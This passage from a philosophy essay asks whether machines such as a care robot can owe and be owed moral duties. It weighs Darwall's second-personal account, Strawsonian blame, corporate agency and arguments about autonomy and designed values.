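Drawing on the contemporary Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Brand and Nannini argue that machines cannot take part in moral duties. A shopkeeper who applies for a loan can demand that the bank judge her application on its merits. Her demand is more than a preference only if she accepts that the bank clerk could demand the same of her if their positions were reversed. A duty therefore has authority over both parties, and each must be able to imagine being in the other's place. Brand and Nannini infer that both must be the same basic kind of being. A machine is not vulnerable or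 mortal as people are, and it does not justify its actions by moral norms as they do, so it cannot swap places with anyone.

The inference relies on too strong a requirement. A man can owe a pregnant colleague time off that he will never be able to claim for himself. He has to accept only that anyone in her position would have the same claim, and a machine might be able to accept that about loans without ever wanting one. Babies are also a difficulty, because they cannot imagine changing places with their parents. Brand and Nannini set children and animals aside as marginal cases and say that the concern does not apply to AI, which takes over the jobs of fully rational adults. But if parents have duties to babies, some duties do not depend on both parties being able to change places. One would then need a separate argument that the party who *owes* the duty must be able to change places.

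A being with duties but no claims would be the opposite of a baby, which has claims but no duties. Kant considered this possibility in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he asked what kinds of beings people can have relations of right and duty with.

| Kind of being | Kant's example | Is there such a relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | Beings without reason | No, because they cannot bind us and we cannot bind them |
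| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes |
| Duties only | Human beings without personality, such as serfs or slaves | No |
| Rights only | God | Not within philosophy, because God is not an object of possible experience |

Kant leaves the duties-only class empty because such beings would be human beings without personality. A person, for Kant, is someone whose actions can count as his own doing, which requires being free and subject to the moral law. Anything with duties is a person in this sense, so the class is empty. A slave-owner who says that his slaves have duties but no rights is treating people as if they belonged to this class.

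Kant still has to explain why persons have rights. In a passage that Schaab quotes in *Kant and the Second Person*, he derives rights from duty. He argues that people know they are free only because they find themselves under a moral command to do their duty. The concept of a right, which is the capacity to put others under an obligation, develops out of that command. On this view, anything that can recognise its own duty can also put others under an obligation.

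### Would the care robot have only duties?

Kant would surely say that the simplest care robot, with its timer and recorded apology, lacks reason and so has neither rights nor duties. A more capable robot that can respond to moral reasons is a harder case. Examples include Torrance's robot soldiers and the artificial agents that Formosa and colleagues think could have duties without being conscious. If such machines are possible, the class Kant thought was empty, beings with duties but no rights, could have members.

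Suppose this robot owes the resident a visit, and a visitor locks it in a cupboard. The visitor has done something wrong, and the resident's claim is enough to explain why, since she is the one who goes without company. The explanation doesn't require the robot to have a claim to be let out so that it can do its duty. If the resident had already told the robot not to come, the visitor would have done nothing to her, and there would be little to complain about except the owner's inconvenience. So a robot could perhaps have a duty without having even the modest claim that nobody stop it from doing that duty.

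A Kantian could reply that this example treats the robot as a way of getting a visit to the resident, like a tram. Locking a tram in the depot does not wrong it, but a tram has no duties. If the robot really bound itself to come, it has a will of its own, which other people must take into account. The dispute is about whether claims come from having a will or from being able to fare well or badly. On the first view, anything that can owe can also be owed. On the second, which Formosa and colleagues hold, a being could have a will and no claims. Kant's remark about serfs does not settle the dispute, because serfs have both a will and a welfare.

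In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues for practical reasons against making robots either moral agents or moral patients. She thinks people can decide what to build as well as how to treat it. If designers avoid giving a machine the capacity to suffer or to long for higher status, nobody will owe it anything. In her words, people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She also argues that makers should not treat a robot as responsible, because they would be disowning responsibility for what they designed.

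Her second point applies especially to machines that have only duties. Such a machine would suit a company well, since it could take the blame for a missed visit and would never ask for anything in return. This is an argument against calling the robot an agent for the company's benefit, or against building a robot that really is one, but it does not show that a being with duties and no claims is impossible.

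### Mutual accountability

Suppose two nurses promise to cover each other's breaks, and all week neither does so. Each has broken her promise, and each had a claim to be covered. But if either complains, the other can fairly reply that she did the same thing. Each seems to have lost her standing to complain but not her claim.

Two parties are mutually accountable when each has the standing to make demands of the other and to ask for a justification, and each must answer when the other does so. The nurses have obligations to each other, but for the moment neither can hold the other to them. Some philosophers would say that someone else, perhaps the ward manager, must still be able to hold them to these obligations. On Stephen Darwall's theory, as Schaab sets it out, a person is obligated only if others can legitimately hold her accountable.

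A demand is also different from a threat. When tit-for-tat defects, it reduces what the other player gains by cheating, which gives her a reason to stop if she cares about points. Nothing in the program requires her to accept that she was wrong to cheat, and explaining that her finger slipped would not change its response.

Machines returned like for like long before language models. It is much less certain whether any machine also has something to gain, because that depends on whether anything is good or bad for it. Neither sense of "reciprocal" works in the central argument. If the word meant returning like for like, premise 2 would be false, because tit-for-tat mimics cooperation and reciprocates perfectly. If it meant mutual advantage, premise 1 would be hard to believe, because a rich recluse whom nobody could help or harm would still do wrong by breaking his word.

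The argument works only if reciprocity means mutual obligation and accountability in both premises. Someone who defends premise 1 by pointing out that moral agents must answer to one another cannot defend premise 2 by saying that machines have nothing to gain.

The game experiments cannot show whether machines meet this requirement, because the players have not promised each other anything. GPT-5.2's partner lost points when the model defected in the last round, but a human who made the same move would not have wronged anyone either, so long as both players understood they were playing for points. An experimenter could let the players exchange promises before the game and count how many each model kept. A model that kept every promise would be an excellent partner, but the experimenter would still not know whether a model that broke one had wronged the other player or had only made a false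 prediction about its own next move.

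## Whether moral agency requires answering to others

Under premise 1 of the central argument, with "reciprocal" read in the right sense, a moral agent must be able to owe others something, answer to them for it, and hold them to what they owe in return. Someone who thinks the care robot could be a moral agent may ask why, since a person might live decently for eighty years without ever wondering whom she answers to.

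The American philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the most developed argument for something like this premise in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). The title refers to the grammatical second person, the "you" one person uses to make a demand of another.

### Darwall's argument

Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, distinguishes three reasons people might give Arnold to get off Bella's foot: she is in pain, and pain is bad; people shouldn't stand on one another's feet; and she is entitled to demand that he move. Only the third is what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, one that depends on one person's authority to make a demand of another.

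Stern explains that an obligation depends on the demands people could legitimately make, not on those they do make, so Bella need not say anything. Slave-owners had an obligation not to keep slaves even where their society made no such demand, and the German government's demand that people persecute Jews did not oblige anyone to do so.

Applied to premise 1, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent has a moral obligation if and only if others could legitimately hold it accountable for failing, without excuse, to do what the obligation requires.
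2. Holding an agent accountable means making a demand with authority, which is different from applying pressure.
3. Such a demand makes sense only if the agent can accept the authority behind it and make the same demand of itself.
4. An agent that can do this shares the authority to make such demands.
5. So only beings that can make demands of one another, and accept them, can have moral obligations.

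Moral agents, by definition, can have moral obligations. If the argument is sound, they must be able to stand in relations of this kind.

According to Schaab, Darwall means by step 1 that attitudes such as blame and resentment would be apt, and that these attitudes carry "an implicit RSVP" because they call for a response. Step 1 is not a claim that anyone may punish the agent. It has some intuitive support. It would be strange to tell a nurse that she had a moral obligation to visit the resident and no excuse for staying away, but that nobody, including herself, could rightly blame her.

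R. Jay Wallace objects that one person can wrong another without defying a demand. A man who reads his sister's diary wrongs her, even if she never thought to forbid it. In Stern's account, Darwall replies that Wallace himself accepts that the victim has a special basis for complaint. If the sister can fairly blame her brother afterwards, she had the authority to demand that he leave the diary alone, whether or not she used it.

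Step 2 rests on a contrast between holding someone accountable and what Darwall calls goading. Bella could offer Arnold ten pounds to move, or threaten to stamp on his other foot. Either might work, but only because of what Arnold already wants. When she holds him accountable, she is trying to get him to move for a different reason, which is that he sees she is entitled to ask. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall mentions experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which people spend their own resources to hold other players accountable. Being held accountable tends to make those players cooperate only when they think it is legitimate. If that is right, people, unlike tit-for-tat, can distinguish a demand from a mere loss even when both take away the same number of points.

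Step 3 follows fairly naturally. If Arnold could respond only to bribes and threats, Bella could influence him but could not get him to recognise her authority. To recognise it, he has to be able to think "I must get off her foot" for the reason she would give. Darwall also argues that this capacity involves autonomy in Kant's sense, the ability to govern oneself by a law that one could will for everybody, but the argument about agency doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

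The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Darwall told Marshall that moral authority comes in two kinds. Anyone, as a representative of everyone, may blame a wrongdoer, but only the victim has the further authority to resent the wrong personally and to forgive it. He compares this with American law, under which the People of California prosecuted O. J. Simpson for murder, while the families of the two victims sued him for damages.

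Arnold's ability to make Bella's demand of himself shows at most that he has the representative kind of authority. Suppose the care robot could see a visitor stealing from the resident's purse and demand that he put the money back. It would be making the demand on her behalf, or on everyone's. This would not show that anyone could owe the robot anything on its own account. Darwall would disagree, because he thinks a person's dignity consists mainly in having this authority equally with everyone else. But a philosopher could accept the first three steps and still think that Torrance's robot soldiers, who protect people and are owed nothing, are possible moral agents. Darwall's argument therefore gives better support to the weaker claim that a moral agent must be answerable than to premise 1 as it stands.

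### Blame needs someone to hear it

Darwall took the idea that blame makes a demand from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson noticed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment responds to the other person's will. Smith's *Gary Watson* gives two reasons resentment may be unwarranted. The person may have had a justification, such as preventing a worse harm, or an excuse, such as having been misled.

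Sometimes a person's condition counts against resenting them. Open University teaching material on Strawson's essay gives a child and an addict as examples. Strawson said that we then tend to take the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. He contrasted this with the participant attitude of ordinary relationships, in which we resent, thank and forgive. He thought we can fight or even negotiate with someone we see objectively, but can only pretend to quarrel with them.

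Someone can take the objective attitude towards a person and still care for him. When a delirious resident hits a nurse, she may check his medication and hold his hand, but she doesn't wait for an apology. She has stopped treating him as answerable, but she still thinks she owes him care. Moor's proposal to repair or reprogram a robot that behaves badly is also an example of the objective attitude, though it is less clear that anyone owes a robot care.

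Gary Watson developed Strawson's idea in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). He argued that resentment and blame are forms of moral address, the beginnings of a communication that makes sense only if the person addressed can understand it. A nurse who swears at a jammed lift isn't morally addressing it, because the lift can't understand her.

This seems to conflict with how people often blame. A woman may blame her dead father for years, or a politician who will never hear of her. Brink and Nelkin (2024) treat moral communication as one of several functions of blame, and point out that we can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. Watson's view can still hold if it concerns whether the target is the kind of thing that can understand a complaint, and not whether the complaint reaches them. The father could have understood his daughter's complaint when he was alive, while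 the lift could never have understood one.

Watson himself saw a worse problem. He discussed Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate their lunch. If only someone who can take in a moral demand can be blamed, a man who responds to no such demands seems to be exempt, and extreme evil would excuse a person from blame. Some philosophers make the same point about psychopaths. A defender of Darwall can say that Harris refused to listen, which is different from being unable to. That is probably true of many cruel people, but the more completely someone ignores moral demands, the less evidence there is that he could do otherwise. Anyone who is sure that such a man does wrong, whether or not he can take in moral demands, should doubt step 3.

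On Strawson's view, as Smith reads it, a person is responsible because it is correct, by the standards of our own practice, to hold him responsible. Smith reverses this explanation. He thinks it is correct to hold someone responsible when he *is* responsible, meaning that he had a decisive reason not to cause the harm and had the capacity to control himself but failed to use it. Roughly, we can tell that he had the capacity if he would have used it in circumstances only slightly different from the actual ones. A nurse who forgot a visit but would have remembered if she had glanced at her list had the capacity to remember, whereas a nurse with a brain injury that destroys her memory for times did not.

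If Smith is right, being answerable is a consequence of responsible agency, not its source. The weaker claim, that moral agents must be able to answer to others, could still be true, because a consequence can be unavoidable. But it would need a different defence, one showing that any being with the capacity for self-control that Smith describes must also have the capacity to take in a demand.

### From shared authority to machines

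Brand and Nannini draw on Darwall and Korsgaard to argue that machines cannot change places with people, and so cannot take part in moral duties or be moral agents. Their argument rests on "shared authority", which they illustrate with Korsgaard's example of French law. I can use French law to oblige you to do something only if it applies to you, and by appealing to it I admit that it applies to me too. From this they conclude that the parties to a duty must share both the reasons that bind them and a basic nature.

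In their example, the law applies to you if and only if you are French. But a Dutch driver in Lyon has to keep to the French speed limit, and she can claim under the same law if a local driver hits her car, even though she may never become French. The law applies to both drivers because they are on the road in France and can follow its rules.

The example therefore supports the requirement of shared reasons much better than the requirement of a shared nature, and so does Darwall's argument. Arnold has to be able to accept Bella's demand, but steps 1 to 3 don't require him to have the same kind of body as Bella or to fear death as she does. Only the requirement of a shared nature would exclude every machine for ever. If a moral agent needs only to share reasons, whether a machine is excluded depends on what it can do.

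Brand and Nannini also grant machines more moral agency than their conclusion suggests. They count AI systems as implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, and say that people and AI are both moral agents to different degrees. On that reading, they deny only that a machine can be a reciprocal moral agent, which is a narrower and more defensible claim.

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, applies the same reasoning to machines that select and attack targets without meaningful human oversight. He derives the rules on how to fight a war, such as the rule against targeting civilians, from Kant's duty to treat people as ends in themselves. A civilian can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must also concede that he could demand the same of her if their positions were reversed. A machine could never be in the civilian's position, because it is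 not concerned with its mortality as people are. It therefore cannot come under the duty, and Brand concludes that such weapons should be permanently banned.

The argument is meant to hold however much machines improve. He thinks the objections of Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, by contrast, depend on what machines cannot yet recognise about the people they target, so better machines might one day overcome those objections.

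But if a weapon cannot have duties, it breaks none when it kills, and this does not show that the commander breaks one by using it. A civilian can already address the commander, who is human and could be a civilian himself. Jenkins and Purves objected that this kind of argument would also prohibit cruise missiles and long-range artillery. Brand replies that a wider ban need not make wars deadlier, because he attributes the lower death tolls of recent wars to smaller conflicts and better medical care. That may answer the worry that his view would lead to more deaths, but it does not explain why the thing that kills must be a party to the rules when a shell is not. Brand admits to some sympathy with those who would accept the weapons to save lives.

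### Children

Beings other than machines are a fairer test of premise 1, because people have settled habits in dealing with them. When a toddler bites another child, nobody thinks he has broken an obligation, and we regard him as neither a moral agent nor responsible for the bite. An eight-year-old who promised to feed the neighbour's rabbit and forgot has let the neighbour down and should say sorry, though we expect less of her than of an adult.

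So moral agency and answerability seem to develop together in children, as the premise predicts. This is weak evidence for the premise, because both could result from a child's growing understanding of how her actions affect other people. If so, children would develop in the same way even if moral agency did not require answerability.

Parents also address demands to children who cannot yet fully accept them. *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* (Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020) describes a carer who points at a drawing on the wall and tells the child to look at what he has done. The carer's demand is better understood as teaching. The carer treats the child as slightly more answerable than he is, partly so that he will become more answerable. The demand would be a mistake if blame made sense only with a competent hearer.

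A carer who corrects a child for drawing on the walls wants him to stop, but she also hopes that he will one day tell himself not to do it, for the sake of the people who live there. One might try correcting a care robot in the same way. Engineers do correct machines until they behave better, but an engineer can be satisfied as soon as the robot stops the unwanted behaviour.

Isern-Mas and Gomila would admit every agent capable of this kind of interaction to the moral community. They argue that Darwall's account presupposes agents with language to make demands aloud, emotions to express them silently, self-control, and some grasp of what others intend. A three-year-old has a little of each. If emotion is necessary, a robot that felt nothing would be excluded. But emotion is included because people often express demands through resentment, and a being that stated its demands in words might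 not need it.

### Animals that act from concern

In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues reported an experiment with rhesus monkeys that had learned to pull chains for food. The researchers then changed one chain so that pulling it still delivered food but also gave an electric shock to another monkey in view. Most of the monkeys avoided that chain, and one went without food for twelve days.

The monkey may have cared about its neighbour, or it may just have found the neighbour's reaction unpleasant. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals do act from concern, and that this concern is a moral reason even if the animal cannot reflect on it. He calls these animals moral subjects because they sometimes act for moral reasons, but not moral agents, because they are not responsible for what they do. Brand and Nannini write that other animals act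 solely through instinct, but this seems hasty, since a hungry monkey's instinct is presumably to eat.

On Rowlands's view, the monkey can have moral motivation, but it is not responsible for what it does and so is not a moral agent. Nobody would blame a monkey that pulled the chain. This fits premise 1, though partly because Rowlands defines agency as requiring responsibility.

The category is still useful because it covers conduct that is morally good but that no one could demand. Darwall's account also allows for such conduct. He told Marshall that blame and esteem are not really opposites. We address the people we blame, but we can esteem someone without addressing them or expecting a reply. We can therefore admire the monkey, or the guide dog that Sullins thought deserved some of its trainer's praise, without assuming that either is answerable to us. If a robot ever acted from real concern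 for the resident, she could admire it in the same way but would still have no claim to its next visit.

### Companies

Unlike the monkey, a company feels no concern for anyone, but people write to it with complaints and expect an answer. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice in which it could do right or wrong, can judge the options by moral standards, and controls which one it takes.

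A sceptic will say that the company is only its members. List and Pettit reply with a voting puzzle, adapted here to a care home. Three directors must decide whether to hire a night nurse. They agree that the home should hire one if and only if residents are in serious danger at night, a nurse would reduce the danger, and the home can afford the salary.

| | Serious danger? | Would a nurse help? | Affordable? | Hire? |
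|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's view is consistent, but if the board follows the majority on every question, it accepts all three reasons for hiring and then refuses to hire. A resident's daughter who read the minutes could fairly demand a better explanation, yet no single director would owe her one, because each could explain their own vote. To give her a coherent answer, the board has to adopt a position that is not just the sum of its members' votes. It might hire the nurse even though no director voted to.

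If List and Pettit are right, companies are agents and bear responsibility for what they do. This gives limited support to the view that an unfeeling machine could be a moral agent, since a company can explain itself, apologise and pay compensation without feeling anything. But the company relies on a person to read the daughter's letter, and that person understands why she is upset and may be ashamed. A robot would have to take in her demand without the help of such a person.

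Reciprocity also involves being owed things by others. Companies are owed things in law, since they can sue for an unpaid bill. But List and Pettit hold that we should give groups rights only so far as this serves individual people. If that is correct, a company is answerable for its conduct but is owed nothing for its own sake. It is then a counterexample to premise 1 in its full form, but not to the weaker claim.

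### A benefactor beyond reach

A rich woman secretly pays for a village clinic. Nobody knows who she is, so nobody can thank her, repay her or ask her anything. She is obviously a moral agent and responsible for what she does. If she had promised the nurses a year's wages and stopped after a month because she was bored, they would be entitled to an explanation, even though they could not ask her for it. Like a castaway who has nobody to owe anything to, she still has the ability that premise 1 requires. Her money and secrecy only make it hard for others to use the authority they have.

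A stranger case is a visitor from another planet who heals the sick because it understands that people suffer and that suffering is bad. But talk of promises, claims and apologies means nothing to it. If a patient says "You told me you would come today," the visitor considers whether coming today would do the most good.

This is roughly what Darwall calls a naive practical reasoner, an agent that acts on the value of outcomes and does not recognise anyone's authority to make demands. He uses it to argue that the ability to act for reasons does not by itself commit an agent to morality. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many Kantians will doubt that such an agent is possible, and that he has not proved them wrong. The review also questions his claim that the naive reasoner misses reasons that the rest of us can see. If it is a possible form of rational agent,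 perhaps it is merely different from us, much as an oak is not defective for being unable to walk.

Suppose the visitor loses interest in the middle of an epidemic and leaves. This would be a catastrophe, but on Darwall's account the visitor had no obligation to stay, so it did nothing wrong. We would not hold it responsible or call it a moral agent in the sense that involves obligation. Yet it seems odd to say that a being that spent years healing people because they were in pain was never a moral agent of any kind.

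### Morality beyond obligation

The example of the visitor shows a limit that Darwall accepts. He told Marshall that his claims concern duty, right and wrong, and related ideas such as moral rights, not everything of moral value. For example, a nurse who stays two hours after her shift to sit with a dying man does something very good that nobody could demand of her, and its value has little to do with accountability.

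If "moral agent" means any being that can act for moral reasons, premise 1 is probably false, and the monkey example may be enough to refute it. If the term means a being that can have obligations, Darwall's argument applies. The second sense is what matters to the resident, because she wants to know whether the robot owed her a visit at four. Learning that it can act for moral reasons would not tell her that. Even if the robot has no obligations, some of what it does may still be morally good.

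Even among obligations, some may not involve a demand. The last person alive would surely do wrong to torture a dog for fun, even though no one would be left to object. Darwall could reply that the last person answers to himself, as a member of the moral community. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives reasons to doubt both parts of this reply. Demands on oneself may be demands only metaphorically, as Aristotle said of injustice to oneself. And people who can truly say "we" don't always form a group that can make demands. If three people on different streets are each caught in a snowstorm, "we are in a snowstorm" is true of them, but they don't form such a group, whereas two children playing patty-cake together do. The moral community may be more like the three people than the children, in which case it couldn't make demands either.

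Darwall requires only that members of the community could legitimately make a demand, not that they actually make it. His account can therefore cover the case of slaves whom nobody spoke up for, and perhaps that of the last person, but the demand becomes more hypothetical with each case. If a demand that nobody will ever make is enough, "others could legitimately demand it" starts to look like another way of saying that not doing it is wrong. It is then less clear why an agent must be capable of actually exchanging demands. The best answer is probably that even a hypothetical demand needs a possible recipient, which a landslide, for example, could not be.

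### Consequentialists

A consequentialist can define moral agency without mentioning accountability. An act is right if no alternative would have better results, and a moral agent is any being that can choose between acts based on their results. Blaming someone is also an act, to be judged by its results. By this definition the healing visitor is a moral agent, and the care robot might be.

Darwall does not think consequentialists can avoid accountability easily. He told Marshall that anyone who offers consequentialism as a theory of right and wrong must say that it is blameworthy to do less than the best without an excuse. Most are reluctant to say so. A woman who gives away a tenth of her income might do more good by giving half, but few people would blame her for giving a tenth. John Stuart Mill did connect wrongness with guilt and sanctions, and Darwall thinks this led Mill towards rule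 utilitarianism, which judges acts by the rules it would be best for people to follow.

A consequentialist can reject this connection and say that the woman acts wrongly, strictly speaking, but that blaming her would discourage other donors. Darwall answers that this is a reason to keep quiet but has no bearing on whether she deserves blame, just as my food is no better because thinking well of my cooking would cheer me up. A tougher consequentialist might then give up desert altogether and talk only of better and worse results. This is consistent, but the resident could then say only that the robot did less good by visiting late than it might have done, and not that it let *her* down, because on this view the same loss to anyone else would have counted exactly as much.

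Some philosophers think Strawson is closer to consequentialism than his followers suppose. McGeer (2014) finds a consequentialist strand in Strawson's defence of our practice of holding people responsible. If the practice is justified by its effects, it could perhaps include machines that behave better in response to blame. Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that robots can be responsible.

### Replacing the question

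Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, would rather stop arguing about premises like this one. They reviewed the debate about artificial moral agents and concluded that its participants often mean different things by "moral agent". Susan and Michael Anderson describe machines that can act rightly or wrongly without being responsible. Coeckelbergh and Stahl describe machines that people might hold responsible even though the machines are not agents. It is hard to say what the two sides disagree about, although their positions sound opposed. Behdadi and Munthe also say that the debate doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to do with a robot.

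Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency. A care home could ask whether its robot should apologise, or whether residents should be able to lodge a complaint against the robot rather than the home. The answers would depend on the value of the robot's work, the harm it might do, and the effect on how people treat one another. They also recommend caution, because they think it is better to include some things that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are.

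This appeals to a manager who must write a complaints policy by Friday. The advice about caution is less convincing, because wrongly including a machine can also harm people. If the home tells a resident to take her complaint to the robot, and the robot cannot answer for anything, she loses her chance of an answer from somebody who can.

Behdadi and Munthe admit that their approach faces what they call the demarcation problem. Any standard strict enough to keep machines out of our practices may also keep out some people. Darwall's standard does this, because a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to accept demands from others or make them of herself, and so would not count as a moral agent. Excluding her is tolerable for most purposes, since it means only that nobody should blame her, and the staff still owe her what they did before. It would be intolerable if only agents could be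 owed anything, which is another reason for caution about the full version of premise 1.

The practical question does not entirely replace the theoretical one either. Stern reports Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You will make a better meal if you do as he tells you, so you have good reason to treat his instructions as orders, but he has no authority over you and cannot insist. In the same way, a home might find that residents feel better after scolding the robot, and decide to let them. The residents' feeling better would be a good reason for the policy, but not for thinking that the robot had answered to anyone.

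Behdadi and Munthe allow the old arguments to inform practical decisions, so they could have the manager also consider whether the robot is actually answerable. But the manager would then have to find out whether the robot can accept a resident's demand as legitimate or only changes its behaviour when she makes one.

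## Whether machines could owe and be owed

Suppose the manager of the care home finds that her robot can tell a fair complaint from an unfair one, and that when a resident's complaint is fair, it accepts that it let the resident down as well as changing its behaviour. This would seem to refute premise 2 of the central argument, at least as it applies to owing. But the robot can do this only because a company built it that way, and some philosophers think that this origin stops it from being responsible for anything.

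### Values that others installed

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, noticed that many arguments against responsible robots are weak because they depend on robots lacking some capacity that engineers can promise to add later. They therefore assume that a robot could have every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They think this robot might still not be a moral agent, because of how it acquired these capacities.

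They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of thought, that she wants a more varied life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele says Ann is autonomous, meaning she governs herself by her own values, and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in their histories.

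Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that it did not arrange to have and cannot get rid of.
3. Every robot needs some built-in goal, such as a reward to maximise, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn.
4. The robot did not arrange to have this goal and cannot get rid of it.
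5. So the robot is not responsible for what it does because of that goal.

On this view, a robot cannot become a moral agent by learning from experience, because its built-in goal guides what it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* and add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they also cannot become partly responsible by working in a team with people.

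Nobody chooses their first values, though. Babies are hungry and afraid long before they can reflect on anything. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they object only to the kind of outside influence that Beth suffered, and they think engineering is closer to that than to an upbringing. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years the killing begins to trouble him, and he gives up almost everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

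But the son presumably changed because he had some sympathy for the people he was killing, and he did not choose that sympathy either. If a permanent, unchosen sympathy doesn't undermine his conversion, a permanent, unchosen goal need not undermine a robot's autonomy, provided the robot can still revise enough of its other values. Step 2 therefore looks too strict.

Step 3 also confuses a reward with a desire. During training, a reward adjusts the system from outside, and the trained system need not want it. Evolution similarly favoured people who left more descendants, without making everyone want as many children as possible. What a trained robot values, if anything, is an open question. Its makers can usually change any values it has more easily than it can. That seems a better reason to doubt its autonomy than the fact that they built it.

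Suppose also that Beth, after the brainwashing, promises to return a student's essay by Friday and forgets. It may be unfair to blame her for caring only about philosophy, but she still owes the student his essay and probably an apology. Similarly, even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that a robot isn't responsible for its character, the robot might still have owed the resident a visit at four.

### Design and upbringing

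The care robot differs from Beth in one respect, since engineers did not overwrite the values of an earlier robot. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) considers another of Mele's examples that is closer to the robot's case. Diana, a being who can foresee everything, assembles an embryo so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. In the version Gudmunsen uses, Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do.

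Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible for his actions. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that responsibility depends on what a person is like and not on how he came to be that way, so both Beth and Ernie can be responsible. John Martin Fischer thinks manipulating an adult can remove responsibility, because the adult then acts from a way of reasoning that is not his own, but Ernie's has been his from the start. If Fischer is right, a robot's values could be its own from the day it left the factory.

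Gudmunsen thinks that neither Beth nor Ernie is autonomous, so he has to explain how they differ from people with ordinary upbringings. He borrows the idea of an action's causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. It is roughly the cause that most reliably accompanies the action when circumstances vary. When a nurse visits a resident, the causal source is normally the nurse's own decision. Her mother's lessons about keeping promises contributed, but she could have spent the afternoon in many other ways consistent with them. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not autonomous in an action if the action's causal source is something another agent did. Parents rarely have that much control, though he thinks that someone whom a cult had indoctrinated from birth might not be autonomous in many of their actions.

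This rule treats people and natural forces differently. Gudmunsen says Beth would still be autonomous if a freak electrical field had given her the same new values, though he accepts that some readers will find this odd. Beth could then be responsible for forgetting the essay if the field had changed her but not if the dean had, even though her values would be the same in both cases. Mele holds that the field would undermine her autonomy too. But anyone who agrees with Mele has to explain why evolution, which gave people many desires they cannot get rid of, leaves their autonomy intact.

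In 2023 Gudmunsen judged that every existing artificial system failed his test, including those that learn from data, because their designers' choices were the causal source of most of what they did. Choosing a robot's desires at random from a list would not help, since the designer would have written the list. Intending the robot to be autonomous would not be enough either, because designers would still decide how it moves, sees and thinks. He has more hope for artificial organisms that evolve, since evolutionary forces would replace a designer as the source of their actions.

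Gudmunsen's verdict on learning systems may be too quick, even by his own test. The designers of a care robot made sure it would respond to falls, and if one kind of sensor had failed, they would have used another. But suppose two residents are upset, and the robot sits with one of them because of what each has told it that week. The designers knew nothing about either resident. The most reliable cause of this choice seems to be the robot's own weighing of what they said. Gudmunsen allows that people can be autonomous in some actions but not others, and the same could be true of a robot.

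### Reliable conformity

Responsibility might not require autonomy. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) follows Strawson in starting from how people actually hold one another responsible, and argues that these practices require much less than philosophers suppose.

Gogoshin gives the example of a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. The friend's resentment gives the man a new reason to keep his promises, because being resented is unpleasant. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anybody resented it, so the resentment does not directly make him better at seeing why it was wrong. It trains him, much as parents train small children with praise and scolding. People also rarely ask why someone did the right thing, and wrongdoers who have to explain themselves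 often make up their reasons afterwards.

Gogoshin concludes that our practices require only sensitivity to praise and blame, and that they produce people who reliably conform to moral norms. On this view, anyone with the capacity to conform in this way is responsible. A robot could have that capacity without feeling the sting of blame, because its programming could affect its behaviour as the sting affects people's. Gogoshin distinguishes this capacity from moral autonomy, which means acting for the moral reason itself. The robots would lack moral autonomy, and Gogoshin does not think designers should aim for it. Being responsible would not be enough to give the robots the rights that people have, so they would be bound by moral norms while others might owe them very little.

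This makes responsibility too easy to acquire. A cash machine reliably pays out the right sum, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible for doing so. Gogoshin has in mind robots that apply norms by themselves in varied situations, but if only conformity to norms matters, it is unclear why the variety of situations should matter too.

The account also has trouble with people who behave badly. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible, even though others treat them as if they had it. A carer who stole from a resident once in twenty years would then be fully responsible, while one who stole every week might not be responsible at all. Most of the residents would say the second carer was more to blame.

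Gogoshin is right that we can't see one another's motives, but they may still matter in our practices. A teacher can mark only what a pupil writes, but she is trying to find out what he understands, so she objects when he copies the right answers from his neighbour.

Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilty or be forgiven, and that people might use them as scapegoats. One reply is that someone can be blameworthy even when it would be inappropriate to blame them. Another is that people whose lives are wrecked by addiction or poverty often cannot make amends either, and that society needs institutions to do it for them. The same institutions could make amends for robots. That might be a good policy, but the resident would get her answer from an institution, and calling the robot responsible would not give her anything more.

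### Punishment and retraining

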